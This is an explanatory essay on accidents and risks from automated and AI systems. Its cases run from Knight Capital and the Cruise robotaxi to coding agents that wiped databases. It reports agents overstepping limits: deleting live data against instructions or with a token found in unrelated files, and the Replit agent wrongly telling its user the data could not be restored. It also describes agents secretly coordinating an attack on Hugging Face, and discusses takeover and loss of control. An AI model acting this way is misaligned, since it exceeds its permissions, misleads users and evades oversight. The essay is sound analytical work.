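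The router was running old code that people had forgotten about, not misjudging an unfamiliar situation. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the orders were complete, but that information never reached the router. A clerk filling orders by hand would have noticed the problem long before the millionth trade, but a simple automated check comparing the number of orders entering the router with the number leaving it would also have exposed the fault.

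Knight's staff had the common sense the router lacked, but it did not help them much. Before the market opened, the system sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned "Power Peg disabled", but nobody acted on them because Knight had not designed these messages as alerts. The account where the unwanted shares piled up had a $2 million limit, but nothing stopped the trading when the account passed it, and the unwanted positions eventually came to more than 3,000 times that amount. While trying to fix the problem, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which started Power Peg on those servers too.

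### A pedestrian under a driverless car

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a Nissan hit a woman who was crossing a San Francisco street against the signal and threw her in front of a driverless taxi in the next lane. The taxi belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs what the taxi did from two investigation reports that Cruise commissioned.

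The car had been tracking the woman for more than half a minute. The paths it predicted for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision, but it did not account for that possibility. Its camera recorded the Nissan hitting her 2.9 seconds before the car itself reached her, yet the car did not slow down. Immediate braking when she entered its lane would still have avoided hitting her, but the car did not respond for about half a second and then hit her at almost full speed.

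The software then made a worse mistake by classifying the crash as a side impact. After standing still for about a twentieth of a second, the car began to pull over, as it was designed to do after a collision. The woman was underneath, and the car dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour. One of its cameras showed her feet and lower legs the whole time.

A lack of common sense was a direct cause of this crash. A driver who has just seen a pedestrian thrown towards the car, felt a bump and lost sight of her will worry that she is under the wheels. The engineers who investigated the crash concluded that an attentive human driver would not have driven on without checking. They found no hardware or software fault. The car lacked a world model in which a person its sensors had lost was still nearby. Infants usually learn before they can talk that things still exist when out of sight.

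Pulling over was also a proxy for safety. It usually helps to get a damaged car out of traffic, but it is dangerous if someone is under the car. Koopman suggests Cruise may have had another reason to want its cars to pull over, since its stranded cars had drawn heavy criticism for blocking streets.

The car was driving itself, with nobody on board and no one continuously supervising it remotely. Remote staff in Arizona connected within five seconds of the impact, but the car was already moving again. It stopped because the woman's body made a wheel slip, which the software treated as a problem with the car's movement. Otherwise it might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

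She suffered severe injuries. California suspended Cruise's permit, the company recalled 950 vehicles, and its chief executive resigned. According to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024), nine other executives lost their jobs and Cruise laid off 24 percent of its staff. Cruise's own conduct contributed to these consequences. According to the investigation report that Cruise (2024) filed with the state, more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met regulators the next day, but its representatives did not point it out to the regulators. Koopman thinks this failure, rather than the crash, was the main reason Cruise had to shut down its service.

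### AI agents that deleted databases

Many companies now let language models write and run code, sometimes on the same systems that hold their customers' data. In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing a coding agent made by Replit. The agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, even though Lemkin had told it not to change anything (Fortune, 2025).

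The agent then told Lemkin that he could not restore the data. He eventually tried the rollback feature anyway and recovered the data. The Stack points out that Replit's own documentation described this feature. If Lemkin had kept trusting the agent, he would have lost data that he could have restored in a few steps.

Missing common sense alone can't explain this accident, because Lemkin had told the agent not to delete the database, so it didn't have to infer what he wanted. The agent's later explanation was that it had panicked. But a model's account of its own reasons can be false, as Claude's account of how it added 36 and 59 was, so we don't know why the agent didn't follow the instruction.

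A more serious case followed in April 2026 at PocketOS, which makes software that car rental firms use to run their businesses. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, its founder, Crane, describes how the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's database. The agent was doing a routine task in a "staging" environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, when it found that some login details did not match. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume, using an access token it had found in a file unrelated to its task.

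Crane had created that token to manage web addresses and did not know that it also allowed deletions. The agent needed only a single command and nine seconds to delete the live database and the backups stored with it. The next morning, the rental firms had no record of the people arriving to pick up cars. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and e-mails.

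The hosting company, Railway, later recovered the data. In Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab concedes that the agent used an older route into the system where deletions took effect immediately. Customers who deleted something through the website had 48 hours to undo it. Railway has since added the same delay to the older route.

When asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test copy. If so, it lacked technical knowledge that a human engineer might also have lacked. But most engineers would have become uneasy earlier, while searching unrelated files for a key that would let them delete something nobody had asked them to delete. The agent did not treat this as a reason to ask Crane.

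Abdelwahab argues that people who realise they have made a mistake stop and ask for help, whereas an agent tends to keep going and may make things worse. But his company had a reason to blame the agent, and people can also make things worse, as Knight's staff did. Crane himself blamed the surrounding systems more than the model, according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*.

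### Accidents by people who understood

People have caused similar accidents despite having the understanding that automated systems lack. In November 1979, NORAD's computers again showed a Soviet attack. UPI (2019) reports that an officer had mistakenly loaded a war-games tape into the wrong machine. President Carter's national security adviser was about to call the president when he learned that the other warning systems showed no attack.

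History News Network's *A History of Nuclear False Alarms* describes an even simpler mistake. A bombardier crouching beside a nuclear bomb in an aircraft grabbed the emergency release lever to steady himself as he stood up. The bomb fell and its conventional explosives destroyed a family's house. Nobody died, partly because the crew were carrying the bomb without its nuclear core. A locking pin might have prevented the accident, though better understanding would not have, and the military soon revised its rules on locking pins.

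So common sense helps prevent accidents when something unexpected happens and there is time to think, as Petrov had. It is less useful against slips, forgotten code and badly labelled switches.

### What made the damage large or small

Some of these accidents did far more damage than others, and how well each system understood its situation does not explain why. The radar that mistook the Moon for missiles made the most absurd mistake, but it did no damage.

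| Accident | What the system could do without approval | How long it went on | What ended it | Could people undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonrise, 1960 | Raise an alarm | Accounts vary | Staff checked the alert | Nothing to undo |
| Satellite alarm, 1983 | Raise an alarm | Minutes | Petrov doubted it | Nothing to undo |
| Flash crash, 2010 | Sell $4.1 billion of futures | About 20 minutes | A five-second pause, then new buyers | Partly, as prices recovered |
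| Knight, 2012 | Trade with the firm's money | 45 minutes | Knight stopped the orders | No |
| Cruise, 2023 | Drive | About 7 seconds of dragging | A slipping wheel | No |
| Replit, 2025 | Change and delete live data | One deletion | It had finished | Yes |
| PocketOS, 2026 | Delete data and backups | 9 seconds | It had finished | Yes, but only later |

A rough formula describes most of these cases:

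$$\text{lasting damage} \approx \text{damage per minute} \times \text{minutes until it stops} \times \text{share that nobody can undo}$$

The damage an automated system can do directly depends on its authority and speed. The SEC wrote that the speed of automated trading can turn a manageable error into an extreme event, and Knight lost about $10 million a minute on average. If the loss built up evenly, a control that halted the router after one minute would have saved about $450 million, even with the same faulty code. The radar at Thule could not do any direct damage because it could not launch anything.

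Links to other systems usually increase the damage. The fall in futures spread to the share market through traders who dealt in both, and the loss of a database at PocketOS disrupted the rental firms that relied on it. But links can also provide independent evidence. Petrov could check the satellite warning against ground radar, and in 1979 other warning systems showed that the reported attack was not real.

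The second term depends partly on whether a person can intervene, which takes information, time and some means of stopping the system. Knight's staff received the first e-mail almost an hour and a half before the market opened, but they did not know what the e-mails meant. Cruise's remote staff could see and hear what was happening, but by then the car was already dragging the woman. No one can react in a twentieth of a second, so a remote supervisor cannot stop a car from moving off that quickly. The car has to wait for the supervisor, as Koopman recommends.

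The remaining safeguards for very fast actions are limits on authority beforehand and ways to undo the action afterwards. A token that could only manage web addresses would have kept the PocketOS agent from deleting anything, and a 48-hour delay on deletions would have let Crane reverse the agent's mistake. Neither safeguard requires the agent to understand more. But injuries can't be undone, so systems that can hurt people need tighter limits than systems that can only lose data.

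### Whether more capable systems have fewer accidents

Developers often expect such accidents to become rarer as models improve. This is plausible for any single task. A better model should be more likely to know what a command will delete, and a better driving system should be better at keeping track of a pedestrian. But the total harm also depends on how many tasks people give a system and how much damage a failure can do:

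$$\text{expected harm} = \text{number of tasks} \times \text{chance of an accident per task} \times \text{average harm per accident}$$

Suppose a company gives an agent 1,000 small jobs a year, and 1 percent of them end in an accident that costs $100. The expected loss is $1,000. A new model has accidents on only 0.1 percent of jobs, so the company gives it 20,000 jobs a year and lets it work on live data, where the average accident costs $5,000. The expected loss is now $100,000, although the new model is ten times as reliable. The company may still come out ahead because it gets twenty times as much work done, but some of the loss may fall on customers who had no say in the decision.

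Cruise's history fits this pattern. Its cars had become good enough to get permission to drive without a safety driver. Koopman argues that a person in the car could have prevented the dragging, and he thinks Cruise removed safety drivers too early and for business reasons. Knight also gave its router access to the market long before the company had adequate ways to stop it.

Greater skill can also increase the risk of accidents when a system is able to do something but cannot yet reliably tell when not to. Crane stresses that he was using a flagship model, because he expected people to say he should have bought a better one. A weaker agent might have reported the login problem and given up. This one found a token, worked out how to use it and wrote a correct deletion command, but did not check what it was deleting. A still better model might have checked.

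A case from August 2026 suggests the opposite. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* describes a developer who asked one of Anthropic's stronger models for a script to clean up temporary files. The software around the model flagged the work as risky and switched to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, which tested whether the script would block deletion of the developer's home directory. The script passed, but the test's clean-up step then deleted the directory. The article suggests that the stronger model might have spotted the error, which is reasonable but unproven. Even the weaker model was a later version than the one at PocketOS.

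Counting incidents can't settle whether AI without understanding poses a serious risk. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* lists 188 cases in which AI agents did damage without any attacker. Cyera is a security company that sells protection against such failures. Calculating an accident rate would also require the number of tasks agents completed safely, which has presumably grown very quickly. The rate could therefore be falling even as the number of accidents rises, and total harm could still increase.

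In September 2026, a developer reported on Reddit that an agent had deleted 48,218 of his working files while repairing copies of them, and that he had no remote backup. According to TechRadar's *'I broke something'*, the copies contained folders that were pointers to the originals, and the agent followed them when it cleaned up. By the developer's account, the agent did ten of its eleven repair jobs without trouble. He has since deleted his post, so the story is hard to check.

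## Why people trust, obey and misuse systems that may not understand

In most of these accidents, people had given a machine more authority than it could handle, sometimes without realising it. Dennett thought this was the main danger of AI. In *The Singularity—an Urban Legend?* (2015), he worried that people would hand "authority far beyond their competence" to machines that are "basically clueless", and he called the fear of a takeover by superior machines a distraction.

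### Handing over decisions one at a time

Dennett points out that each step towards relying on machines makes sense when people take it, and he says it doesn't matter whether the machine thinks. It would be foolish to do long sums on paper with a calculator to hand, and a phone keeps track of where its owner is better than the owner does. If a diagnostic system is provably more reliable than any human diagnostician, a doctor who overrules it risks a malpractice suit.

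He sees nothing wrong with this as long as people keep up their own skills and don't deceive themselves about the machines, but he doubts they will manage either. When a machine does something impressive, the public imagines that it contains an intelligent agent much like a human being. People then ask it to do things its designers never intended, and believe the results. Meanwhile they lose the skills they have stopped using.

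Sensible deference to a machine can weaken the checks on it. Suppose that a disease is either present or absent, that a diagnostic system is right about 95 percent of patients and a doctor about 90 percent, and that their mistakes are independent. They will disagree about 14 percent of patients, and the system will be right in about two thirds of those cases, so a doctor with nothing else to go on should defer to it. But a disagreement also shows that one of them is wrong, and deferring can hide this. If the hospital instead orders a conclusive test whenever the two disagree, the only mistakes left are those that both of them make.

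| The doctor's own accuracy | Patients who need the further test | Wrong diagnoses that remain |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 14% | 0.5% |
| 60% | 41% | 2% |
| She no longer forms an opinion | None | 5% |

Even if nobody believes the system understands medicine, a doctor who has deferred to it for years may slip from the first row to the second. She then misses more of the system's mistakes and raises about four times as many false alarms. The hospital might reasonably stop paying for tests that nearly always confirm the system's answers, which would leave nobody checking them.

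The essay contains no measurements of how quickly people lose such skills. In another version of the warning, which Philosophy Break quotes, Dennett says people will cede authority because they "over-estimate the comprehension of our latest thinking tools". His example of the doctor shows that a good track record and the fear of a lawsuit can be enough to make people cede authority, even if they don't overestimate the machine. People who do overestimate its comprehension may go further and trust it with tasks for which it has no track record.

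### ELIZA and the stochastic parrot

Dennett's example of this habit was ELIZA, a program that the MIT computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum described in 1966. Its best-known script imitated a psychotherapist. ELIZA looked for keywords in what the user typed, swapped words such as "my" and "your", and fitted the result into a ready-made reply. If a user typed "My boyfriend made me come here", ELIZA could answer "Your boyfriend made you come here". If it found no keyword, it used a stock phrase such as "Please go on".

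ELIZA contained no information about boyfriends, but therapists often ask patients to explain things, so the gap didn't show. Weizenbaum later recalled that his secretary, who had watched him work on ELIZA for months and knew it was only a program, asked him to leave the room after a few exchanges with it. This is a single anecdote, but it suggests that telling people how a system works may not stop them from treating it as a listener.

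Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, offer an explanation of why fluent text has this effect. People communicate by working out what others believe and intend. Even when they read something by a stranger, they build a rough picture of the writer and of the assumptions they share. They cannot easily switch this habit off, so they also apply it to text from a language model.

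According to the paper, such text has no writer with intentions. The model strings together sequences of words according to how often they occur together in its training data, "without any reference to meaning". The paper calls such a system a stochastic parrot ("stochastic" means governed by probabilities). If one side of an exchange means nothing by its words, the other side's sense of having understood an implied message is an illusion, and the coherence of the text is "in the eye of the beholder".

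Bender, Gebru and colleagues also say that the text is not based on any model of the world, but later experiments on Othello and on the capital of Texas count against that as a general claim. Their account of readers doesn't depend on it. Readers would fill in a writer's intentions whether or not the model had a picture of the world, so their feeling that a text makes sense is poor evidence about how it came about.

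Text can be useful even if no writer means it. People rightly rely on a thermometer, which has no intentions, because someone has tested it. The more practical worry in the paper is that synthetic text can enter a conversation without any person or organisation being accountable for its truth.

*Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of "AI"*, a lecture by Bender (2026), uses an example to show what accountability adds to a conversation. A woman wondering whether to take her umbrella asks her companion if it is raining, and he says yes. She concludes that he thinks she should take it, and he objects that he didn't say that. His answer committed him to the claim that it was raining, but she inferred the advice herself. Because he is there, they can sort out the misunderstanding, and she can blame him if it turns out to be dry. A chatbot can also answer her next question, but nobody is committed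 to its answers unless the company behind it stands by them.

Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after a machine translation turned his Facebook post, which said "good morning" in Arabic, into "attack them" in Hebrew. Bender, Gebru and colleagues point out that readers of a clumsy translation can at least see that something may be wrong. A more fluent translation contains fewer such clues, even if it is just as inaccurate.

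Razeghi (2026), in *Human–AI Co-Interpretation for Responsible AI*, extends the worry to courts and classrooms, where people may treat a model's reading of a law or a text as settled when experts would defend several readings. He uses two terms from automation research. In a commission error, a person accepts wrong advice, as when a nurse gives the dose on the screen although the chart shows it is too high. In an omission error, a person fails to act or check because the machine gave no prompt, as when no alarm sounds and a nurse overlooks a patient who is getting worse. Razeghi wants systems to show several labelled readings with their sources, which might reduce both kinds of error. His argument is conceptual, and he has not tested whether people would read the alternatives.

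### Following a robot through smoke

The best-known experiment on excessive trust in machines, reported in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016), involved no conversation. Volunteers went through a navigation task with a robot guide, which guided half of them badly. Minutes later, the researchers filled the place with artificial smoke and set off fire alarms, and each volunteer had to decide whether to follow the robot.

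All 26 followed the robot, including those who had just watched it fail. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* (2016), Robinette said his team had expected some people to trust the robot, but not all of them. In further small trials, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, and most people still didn't leave the way they had come in.

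Only about 13 people had seen the robot do badly. Even if one in five people would refuse to follow such a robot, there would be about a 5 percent chance that all 13 people in a group would follow it. So the experiment shows that following a bad guide is common, but not that everyone would do it. The researchers called their evidence preliminary.

It is also unclear whom the volunteers trusted. Schneier (2016) reports in *People Trust Robots, Even When They Don't Inspire Trust* that the researchers suspected the robot had become an "authority figure" under the pressure of an emergency. A reader of his article suggested that the robot might only have stood in for the person who had told the volunteers to follow it. People in an experiment may reasonably assume that nobody will let them get hurt. But an employee whose manager tells her to use software is in much the same position, and her trust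 in the manager can also make her follow the software's bad advice.

In simulations without a realistic emergency, people did stop trusting a robot that had made mistakes. *Effective Robot Evacuation Strategies in Emergencies* (2020) likewise cites some studies that link trust to a robot's performance and others that find people quickly trust automated systems too much. Time pressure may explain some of the difference. Petrov had a few minutes to compare his satellite warning with other evidence, whereas someone in a smoky corridor has to choose a direction immediately.

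### Arguing against AI

Language models can also change people's opinions. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), with contributions from the UK government's AI Security Institute and several universities, is the largest comparison so far of AI systems with skilled human persuaders. It analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the experiments on opinions, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes with a person or an AI system, without being told which, and then rated it again.

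The researchers chose skilled people for the human side and gave them incentives to do well. They ran a tournament with 1,154 members of the public and invited about the top tenth. They also recruited 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. They let the debaters choose the issues and paid them to prepare. They hired professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm as well. The best performers in these groups won prizes of up to £1,000.

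The table shows how far each group moved participants' opinions, compared with participants who had only chatted about a neutral topic.

| Human persuaders | Points gained | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

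For the coaching, 43 of the debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their past conversations. They put more facts into their messages afterwards, but the improvement in their results was too small to distinguish from chance.

The AI's lead disappeared only when the researchers limited it to roughly the debaters' length and speed, and it then did no better than the coached debaters. It normally wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54. Under the limits, its checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. Across all the groups, human and AI, the average number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in persuasiveness. That is a correlation across only 13 conditions, and the limits changed more than the number of claims, so other causes may have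 contributed.

True claims did not work noticeably better than false ones. Participants' ratings of whether their partner had "lied or made things up" were almost unrelated to the share of inaccurate claims (a correlation of 0.05, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). Their feeling of having learned a lot was linked as strongly to inaccurate claims as to accurate ones. This evidence, some of the best recent work on the subject, suggests that people hardly notice wrong information from AI when they have no easy way to check it.

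Hackenburg and colleagues can't tell why making more claims is more persuasive. Each claim may add a little, or a longer list may be more likely to include the argument that suits a particular reader. Readers may also take the length of the list as a sign that the case is strong. If so, much of the persuasion would come from the readers themselves, as the stochastic parrots argument would predict.

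None of the explanations requires the messages to mean anything to the AI, although it did need enough functional understanding to produce relevant arguments. The results also bear on Davis's claim that a master manipulator needs a good understanding of human morality, because they suggest that an AI system may be able to win many ordinary arguments just by supplying a lot of information. The same method may not persuade an operator to leave a dangerous machine running, since an operator has more at stake and can look things up.

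### Donations and decay

People can change a survey answer without giving anything up, so the researchers also tested whether AI could persuade them to donate money. Participants talked to either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for Save the Children, and could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers raised an extra 6.6 pence per person and the AI an extra 21.3 pence. Participants also rated the AI as more empathetic than the canvassers, so modern AI can evidently seem like a good listener, as ELIZA did. Claude did not need to care about children to raise the money, because the researchers had given it that goal.

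Most of the effect on opinions wore off. When the researchers recontacted participants in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect the effect of the human persuaders. In the donation experiment, they could detect neither effect after about four and a half months. The participants were paid volunteers who typed to strangers for a quarter of an hour. A campaign would have trouble getting most voters to do that, and friends or doctors might be more persuasive than strangers. Hackenburg and colleagues don't know whether repeated conversations would make the effect last.

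Dennett had worried about AI that passes for a person before these results appeared. In a 2023 article in The Atlantic, he called such systems "counterfeit people" and wanted the law to punish both making them and passing them on, as it does with counterfeit money. Under such a law, people would know whom they are dealing with, which matters before they fall in love or send a stranger their savings. It might do less about ordinary persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not reduce their effect, and Weizenbaum's secretary responded as she did even though she knew she was talking to a program.

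### When the user supplies the motive

The fundraising experiment had a worthy cause, but a swindler could give the same kind of instruction. A tool can do harm without a motive of its own if its user has one, which is why Searle could easily imagine people programming robots to kill. Bender, Gebru and colleagues describe how GPT-3, a language model from 2020, could write posts in the voice of a conspiracy theorist. An extremist group could fill a message board with these posts so that potential recruits would feel surrounded by people who agreed with them. The group doesn't care whether the posts are true, so it can use a model that cannot tell true from false.

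In such cases AI mainly removes a shortage of labour. A swindler who writes his own messages can deceive only so many victims at once, and Hackenburg and colleagues list scams and personalised influence campaigns among the activities that this shortage has limited. They also note that companies that build the most persuasive systems could gain influence by choosing which positions their models argue for.

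Other kinds of misuse require skills that most people lack, so the risk depends on how much a system adds to what its user could do without it, which researchers call "uplift". The most feared case is someone with no training who uses AI to make a dangerous virus. Language models do well on written tests about laboratory work, but the tests don't measure whether a beginner can do the work with a model's help.

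### A trial with beginners in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to two groups. One group could use the internet but not AI tools. The other could use both the internet and the leading language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous questions. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone on tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They tried to produce a type of virus that laboratories use to carry genes into cells.

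Four of the 77 people with language models finished the three core tasks (5.2 percent), as did five of the 76 without them (6.6 percent). A difference this small could easily be due to chance.

Language models did seem to help with parts of the work. In the AI group, 68.8 percent of people succeeded at growing cells, the easiest of the core tasks, compared with 55.3 percent of the other group, though this difference too could be chance. For 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, a higher share of people reached the step in the AI group. When the researchers later pooled the results, they estimated that a model makes success at a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes no help and even some harm.

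So few people finished that the trial cannot rule out substantial help from AI. Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted that 12 percent would finish without AI and 27 percent with it. The actual rates were much lower, so the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success.

The trial is also weak evidence about the models of late 2026. GPT-5 became available to the participants only on day 28, and newer systems can complete much longer tasks on a computer. It is unknown whether they also give beginners more help at a laboratory bench, and finding out would take another trial. The participants also didn't have to obtain the materials, set up a laboratory or join the tasks into one complete process. These extra steps would make misuse harder than the trial suggests, but a user with more practice at questioning models, or with better tools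 built around them, might get further than these beginners.

Between the second and eighth weeks of the trial, the people who used language models came to find them less helpful, while the people without access became more convinced that a model would have helped them. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. The models often gave wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong chemicals. The AI group started requesting materials sooner but asked for the right ones at about the same rate as the other group.

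In a laboratory, bad advice eventually shows up as dead cells or a failed test. Participants in the persuasion study saw no such consequences when they believed a false claim, which may be why they had so little idea how accurate their partner was. The same may be true of Dennett's doctor if she never learns what happened to the patients whose cases she deferred to the machine on.

Hong and colleagues also think that beginners may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next, whereas experts can discard bad suggestions and use good ones. If so, a model's lack of understanding gives some protection against an untrained user with bad intentions, who can't spot its mistakes, but much less against a trained biologist, who needs the model only to save time and can correct them.

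## How large the harm could become

Most of the accidents so far have hurt a few people or cost one company a lot of money. In *Smart Machines are Not a Threat to Humanity*, the computer scientist Alan Bundy (2017) argues that AI is dangerous because it is too dumb. He thinks harm from dumb machines generally stays on this scale, threatening individual people but not humanity.

Bundy argues that there are many kinds of intelligence, not a single scale on which machines are overtaking us, and that AI systems tend to be excellent at one thing and useless at everything else. For example, the car that won a US military contest for driverless vehicles in 2007 could not play chess, and the chess computer Deep Blue could not move the pieces on a real board. People who see such a system do well assume that it is clever in other ways too, and they use it where it doesn't work. A diagnostic system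 may then recommend the wrong treatment for a disease it was not built to diagnose. The patient may die, but the harm is limited to that patient.

This picture of AI is dated, because one language model can now write programs, give medical advice and argue about politics, so the same weakness can cause trouble in many places. Bundy did expect the areas of competence to widen and the gaps to shrink without disappearing, which fits recent test results. But even a very narrow machine can do enormous damage if people let it control something dangerous, which is why Bundy makes an exception for weapons of mass destruction.

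### Machines in control of weapons

Bundy's example is the Strategic Defense Initiative, or "Star Wars", which President Ronald Reagan and the physicist Edward Teller proposed in 1983. Satellites would detect Soviet missiles at launch, and x-ray lasers would destroy them before they reached orbit. The system would have had only seconds to act, so no person could have checked its decisions.

Bundy and many other computer scientists argued that the system would most likely react to a false alarm and start the nuclear war it was supposed to prevent. For instance, if it had mistaken a harmless rocket for an attack and shot it down, Soviet leaders might have taken that as the first blow. British defence scientists working on the project admitted to Bundy's group that they agreed. The United States later turned the project into what Bundy calls a saner programme.

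Requiring human approval can greatly reduce the risk of war, even if the machine still understands just as little. For a rough calculation, suppose that the sensors raise one convincing false alarm every ten years, and that firing on a false alarm leads to war one time in four. Over forty years, a system that fires by itself has about a 68 percent chance of starting a war. If officers have to approve each firing and they catch 99 of every 100 false alarms, the chance falls to about 1 percent.

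Bishop makes the same exception in *Fear artificial stupidity, not artificial intelligence*, where he writes that the physicist Stephen Hawking was right to fear for humanity's future, even though machines will never have all of our mental abilities. The autonomous weapons that worry Bishop could escalate a conflict especially fast if they faced each other. If two such systems always answered an attack with 20 percent more force than they detected, the force after 25 responses would be about 95 times what it was at the start, even though neither had instructions to start a large war. This could happen before people had time to intervene.

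The philosopher Michael Huemer takes a similar position in *How Much Should You Freak out About AI?*. He argues that fluent text is not good evidence of a mind, using a version of Searle's room in which the person inside spends about a million years multiplying and adding numbers to work out a chatbot's reply. He still thinks AI could be dangerous. In 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road. The software had detected her six seconds earlier but did not recognise her as a person until it was too late, and the backup driver was not watching. Huemer thinks nobody watching the road would have hit her, and he fears that a similar error in a weapons system could trigger a war.

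Huemer doubts that such an error could cause human extinction. Killing everyone would take a very complicated plan, with a countermeasure for everything people might do to survive. He finds it hard to see how a faulty program could take exactly the right steps by accident. He points out that the Uber car only failed to brake and did not swerve to follow Herzberg.

This is a good argument against accidents that would require many well-chosen steps, but it doesn't apply when people have already done the planning. Governments have spent decades making it possible to destroy cities at short notice, and a machine in control of those weapons would only have to give the order. In *AI risk ≠ AGI risk*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus writes that a single idiot with the nuclear codes could in principle destroy the world. More recently, in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, he warned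 that governments have started to use unreliable AI in war. He thinks this could escalate a war by accident and kill thousands or millions of people.

A nuclear war might still leave survivors. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, examined whether AI could cause human extinction through nuclear weapons, pathogens or deliberate changes to the climate. According to the Los Angeles Times' *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026), they could not rule it out, but found that each method would require human action and that anyone who tried it would face significant obstacles. A machine without understanding could therefore destroy countries if people gave it the means, but whether it could end humanity is much less clear.

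### Many systems failing on the same day

Systems that control nothing especially dangerous can still do widespread damage if they all fail together. Suppose 1,000 hospitals each use an automated system to run their pharmacy, and each system has a 0.1 percent chance of failing on any day. On average, one system fails each day. If the failures are independent, the daily number stays close to this average.

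Now suppose that the hospitals all use the same model, and that the one situation it can't handle arises at all of them at once on one day in 1,000. The average is still one failure a day, but all 1,000 systems fail on the same day.

| | Unrelated failures | One shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Average failures per day | 1 | 1 |
| Days with no failures | about 37% | 99.9% |
| Chance that ten or more fail on a given day | about 1 in 9 million | 1 in 1,000 |
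| Chance of a whole year without failures | practically zero | about 69% |

Systems with a shared blind spot do much more harm when they fail, because they all fail on the same day. If one hospital's pharmacy fails, nearby hospitals can send medicine, unless theirs have failed too. If the damage grows with the square of the number of systems that fail on the same day, the average daily damage is about 2 units for unrelated failures and 1,000 for shared ones. A hospital regulator would probably still prefer the systems with the shared blind spot, because a year-long trial would usually find nothing wrong with them. Even if the blind spot caused only a tenth of each system's failures, all 1,000 would fail together about once every 27 years.

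Copies of a model all have the same gaps in their knowledge, while human pharmacists' gaps vary with their training and experience. This makes a lack of common sense more dangerous in a widely used machine than in a person, although an ordinary programming error could have the same effect.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly and stay under human control, but they concede that failures on this scale are possible. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they write that an agent controlling almost every consumer device might cause a catastrophic loss of data. They consider such a concentration of power a bigger problem than the accident, and they want to prevent it by decentralising the technology. Decentralisation would help if different companies' models had different blind spots. But models trained separately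 can still organise concepts in similar ways, so they may have some similar blind spots.

Damage can also spread between connected systems. In the flash crash, a fall in futures reached the share market within minutes, even though each trading program did only one job. This is evidence against the claim in Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) that when current systems pursue the wrong goal, the harm stays within a particular domain because the systems are narrow.

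The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 showed that connected agents can also work together. According to The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, a swarm of some 1,200 OpenAI agents planned it on secret message boards that they had built without permission. METR, which investigated the incident, found that about 700 of them joined the attack. The Nation says the agents showed no superhuman intelligence but were persistent and well coordinated. One of the investigators, Ajeya Cotra, wrote that the incident felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover. That is a subjective impression, and the known damage was far from catastrophic. Still, the incident is a good reason not to rely on tests of a single agent to judge what a large group can do.

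### A gradual loss of control

People might also lose control without any single disaster. The philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as a single decisive event in which humanity fails. Atoosa Kasirzadeh argues in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) that smaller harms could also accumulate until they pass a critical threshold. Jedlička summarises her scenario in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) as a combination of manipulation by AI assistants, digital and biological attacks, surveillance, economic upheaval and violations of rights.

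There might be a threshold above which damage accumulates. For example, a country that can repair ten serious disruptions a year keeps up if nine occur each year. If eleven occur, it falls behind by one a year, and faster if the unrepaired damage slows later repairs. This can happen even if none of the disruptions is worse than those the country used to cope with.

Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose their influence over society without hostile AI or any single breakthrough. Companies would replace workers and then decision-makers with AI, AI-generated material would reshape culture, and governments would let AI run more of the state. Each change might make an institution more efficient. But institutions serve people partly because they need people. A government that depends on taxes from its citizens and obedience from its soldiers has to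 keep both groups reasonably content. If machines did the work and the policing, most people would have much less bargaining power.

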